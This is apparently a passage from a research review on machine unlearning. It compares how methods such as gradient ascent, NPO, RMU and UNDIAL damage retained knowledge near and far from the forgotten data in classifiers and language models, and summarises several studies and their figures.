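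Average accuracy is again a poor measure of local damage. Influence unlearning matched the retrained model to within 0.3 points over all kept pictures but lost 25 points on kept couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so the kept couches are about 250 of 49,750 kept pictures, and a 25-point loss on them lowers the average by only 0.13 points. The risk to any one picture was highest near the deleted ones, but most of the additional misclassified pictures were of other things. Gradient ascent misclassified about 650 more kept pictures than retraining did, and only about 83 of those were couches.

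Dolgova and Stich also prove a version of the distance effect for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a list of features. After gradient ascent on one deleted example with features $x_f$, the expected extra loss on a retained example with features $x_q$, compared with retraining, is

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\cdot c\cdot\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the number and size of the steps but not on the retained example. The inner product appears squared, unlike in the one-step calculation. The original model already fits its data as well as it can, so a shift in its predictions improves some and worsens others. Those gains and losses nearly cancel on average, which leaves the squared term. For feature vectors of equal length, cosines of 0.6 and 0.05 now give damage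 that differs by a factor of 144 instead of 12.

The proof also implies that, with a feature vector of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step increases the error on the deleted example by 20 percent, so the error is about six times as large after ten steps.

A related proof covers unlearning that combines random labels with training on the whole retain set. In an idealized setting where training runs to convergence, the unlearned model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example but can still differ on new examples near the forget set. A benchmark that tests the same retain examples the method trained on, as TOFU does, could miss this damage entirely.

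These are small classifiers, and a deleted picture of a couch has hundreds of near-duplicates, while a fact about a person usually doesn't. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) also studied image classifiers and added a test set of the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Its method reduced the damage to those pictures in all eleven settings by choosing which weights to change based on how important they were for both the forgotten and the retained data.

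### Language models and damage predicted in advance

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the decline in language models using 100 forget sets. They used a separate embedding model to sort Wikipedia passages into ten groups by meaning, then drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. After each unlearning run, they tested the forgotten passages, other passages from the same group and passages from the other nine groups.

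The main measure is perplexity, which rises as a text becomes harder for the model to predict. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the logarithm of a perplexity ratio gives the rise in loss. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions written from the same passages. The middle column shows the rise in loss, calculated from the perplexity ratios.

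| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Rise in loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 4.97 | 1.60 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same group | 3.49 | 1.25 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other groups | 2.31 | 0.84 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Damage declines with distance, as expected, but only gradually. The loss on unrelated passages rose about half as much as the loss on the forgotten ones. Gradient ascent without a retain loss probably damages the model's general ability to predict text, which every passage depends on. Accuracy, however, fell by 9 points on the forgotten passages and by 3 to 4 points on the others, with little difference between the same group and the rest. Su and colleagues checked accuracy only for this combination of model and method.

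The same order held under NPO and UNDIAL, in both Llama and Qwen models. But with those methods, perplexity on the passages to be forgotten rose to at most 1.65 times its old value, and in some cases to only 1.05 times. A 5 percent rise means the model has hardly forgotten the passage, so these runs provide little evidence about damage at a useful level of forgetting.

Su and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the original, because retraining Llama without the 50 passages isn't feasible. The lack of a retrained model probably matters little here, since 50 passages are a tiny share of the training data. Leaving them out should barely change how well the model predicts other text, so nearly all the damage counts as collateral.

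Their second aim was to predict the damage without running the unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, the quantity to predict is

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the test set})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

This is the share of the forgetting that spreads beyond the forget set. In the table above, it is 0.78 for the same group and 0.52 for the others. The predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the centers of the two sets. Su and colleagues tested the predictors on groups that were not in the training data.

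Damage fell as the distance between centers grew, and this distance was the strongest single feature. On one group set aside for the final test, the best predictor for each model explained 87 to 89 percent of the variation in $\rho$ under UNDIAL, 71 to 75 percent under gradient ascent and 58 to 69 percent under NPO. These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictors work, because the best of three was chosen after the results were known.

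Distance between centers does not account for all of this. In a control experiment on Llama, Su and colleagues ranked the pairs by predicted damage and correlated that ranking with the true one (1 is a perfect match). Features of the centers alone gave correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using all 80 features raised gradient ascent to 0.54 and NPO to 0.56 but left UNDIAL almost unchanged at 0.59. Elsewhere, the paper reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models under what it describes as the same kind of test. The two sets of figures cannot both be right for the same experiment, so it remains uncertain how accurately the method ranks pairs.

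### Training more on nearby knowledge

If damage concentrates near the target, a method could take more of its retain data from that area. *What Should LLMs Forget* does this with a reinforcement-learning method tested on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. It first compares the model's answers to retain questions before and after unlearning, and confirms that they changed more when the model's representation of the question was closer to the forget set.

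The method ranks all retain examples by distance and samples the closest more often. An example with rank $k$ among $n$ gets the weight

$$1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{k}{\lceil\alpha n\rceil}\right)$$

In one of the RWKU runs, $\alpha$ was 10 percent and $\beta$ was 3. With 1,000 retain examples, the closest would get a weight of almost 4, the 50th a weight of 2.5, and everything from the 100th onward a weight of 1. The distances hardly changed during training, so the method calculates them only once.

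It measures distance with the Mahalanobis formula, which gives less weight to directions in which the forget examples already vary a lot. This formula distinguished forget examples from retain examples better than Euclidean distance and cosine did, but that comparison does not test how well the formula predicts which retain examples unlearning will damage.

The table shows the effect of the extra sampling under two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Higher values are better for neighbors, and lower values are better for the forgotten person. Adversarial prompts are designed to make the model reveal what it should have forgotten.

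| Run | Neighbors | Forgotten person: all tests | Plain questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, equal sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| PPO, more nearby examples | 67.7 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, equal sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, more nearby examples | 71.1 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

The neighbor score rose by about six points in both cases but stayed far below the original model's 87.6. The overall forgetting score hardly moved, which seems to contradict the calculation that retain data close to the target restore it. In the separate tests, however, plain questions drew out less about the forgotten person, while adversarial prompts drew out more under both algorithms. The model may therefore have kept more of the knowledge but refused to give it when asked plainly.

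Dahal and colleagues also train on neighbors. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with a retain loss on ten facts close to each target. To test how much the choice of facts matters, they replaced up to 80 percent of them with facts about random entities more than five links away. The retain score stayed between 0.88 and 0.91, and they conclude that the method tolerates badly chosen neighbors. But the forgetting score in these runs was only 0.06 to 0.09, where 1 is complete forgetting. In the main experiment, the same model scored 0.07 before any unlearning. The models in these runs had forgotten almost nothing, so there was little damage to neighbors for the retain loss to prevent.

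Dahal and colleagues' RWKU experiment is more informative because NEDS was trained on general questions instead of neighbors. The score on the forgotten people fell from 79.6 to 50.9 and the neighbor score fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while factual accuracy and fluency on general tests barely changed. With NPO, the neighbor score was still 86.7, but the score on the forgotten people was also higher, at 69.7. They attribute the drop in the neighbor score to entanglement between neighbors and targets, but the lack of training on neighbors is an equally plausible cause.

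*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that training on retain data near the forget set can restore what a model was made to forget. The researchers made a model forget 50 examples of harmful advice on subjects such as drugs and weapons, until a classifier flagged none of its answers as harmful. They then collected harmless questions that the model could no longer answer and trained it on those. When they used a KL loss that pulled its answers back toward the original model's, the average score on questions near the forget set rose from 3.5 to 7.2 out of 10, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 90 percent. Ordinary training on the same questions improved the score about as much, but raised the share of harmful answers to only 10 percent. How much harmful behavior returns therefore depends heavily on the form of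 the retain loss, as well as on how close the retain data is to the forget set.

### Damage that distance misses

Ko and colleagues built those harmless questions in two ways. For the "adjacent" set, a language model wrote ordinary questions around keywords from the forget data. If a text explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For the "latent" set, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer with gibberish. A filter removed any question that could be answered from the forget data. The table shows the average quality of answers before and after unlearning, rated from 1 to 10 by a language model. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers. RMU removed the WMDP biology knowledge, and the other three methods removed the harmful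 advice.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Adjacent questions | Latent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain loss | 53.5 → 51.6 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 53.5 → 53.6 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.2 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.7 → 1.0 |

The model unlearned with NPO scored as well on MMLU as before, but its answers to 32 percent of the adjacent questions were of the lowest quality. Ko and colleagues wrote these questions without seeing the unlearned models' responses, so the percentage is a fair estimate of how often the model answers such questions badly. The percentage also reflects the question format, since MMLU is multiple choice and these questions require a written answer.

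The search for latent questions kept only those that had produced gibberish. The finding that 98.7 percent of them got the lowest score under RMU therefore shows that such failures exist and that a search can find many of them, but it does not measure how often they occur in general. Ko and colleagues describe latent knowledge as broad and unrelated to the forget set, but they did not measure its distance from that set. For RMU, they note that the latent questions resemble the adjacent ones in meaning, and one of their examples is a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. For the other three methods, the latent questions varied slightly more in meaning than the adjacent ones, which is only weak evidence of damage far from the target.

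Adding the discovered questions to the retain set did not solve the problem. Ko and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching, adding and unlearning three times. The adjacent score rose from 3.5 to 6.1, fell to 2.4, then rose to 4.7. Each time, a new search found questions that the model answered with gibberish. Testing only on a fixed retain set would have shown the first repair but not the new failures.

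In some experiments, closeness does not strongly predict damage. *UPCORE* (2025) made a model forget one topic at a time and looked for properties of the forget set that predict the loss of utility. Utility fell more when the forget questions produced more varied internal states in the model. Gradient similarity showed no strong correlation with the loss of utility. This result is compatible with the one-step calculation, which concerns damage to a single retained example, because *UPCORE* compared whole forget sets using one combined utility score.

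Another result in *UPCORE* is harder to reconcile with measuring distance by topic. The model was trained to forget one group of short factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with a group about another topic as retain data. GPT-4o also wrote neighbor questions related to the forgotten topic. *UPCORE* scored each set by the area under a curve of retained knowledge against forgetting, so that the result does not depend on when training stops. Under gradient ascent, the neighbors scored 0.57 and the retain topic only 0.49, although the retain topic was further away, had a perfect score before unlearning and was part of the training. The retain prompts came from the same dataset as the forgotten ones and had the same form, which may explain the extra damage. That would agree with Chang and Lee's finding that unlearning damages answers to questions with a similar form more than answers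 about related people. Under refusal training the two sets scored about the same, and under NPO the neighbors scored slightly worse.

How well the model had memorized an example also matters. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024), unlearning one set of training examples also weakened the model's memory of similar training examples outside that set. It had no significant effect on equally similar texts from outside the training data. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model cannot lose its memory of a text it wasn't trained on. RWKU and GONE account for this by keeping only questions that a model could answer before unlearning, but a correct answer doesn't show how firmly the model had learned the fact.
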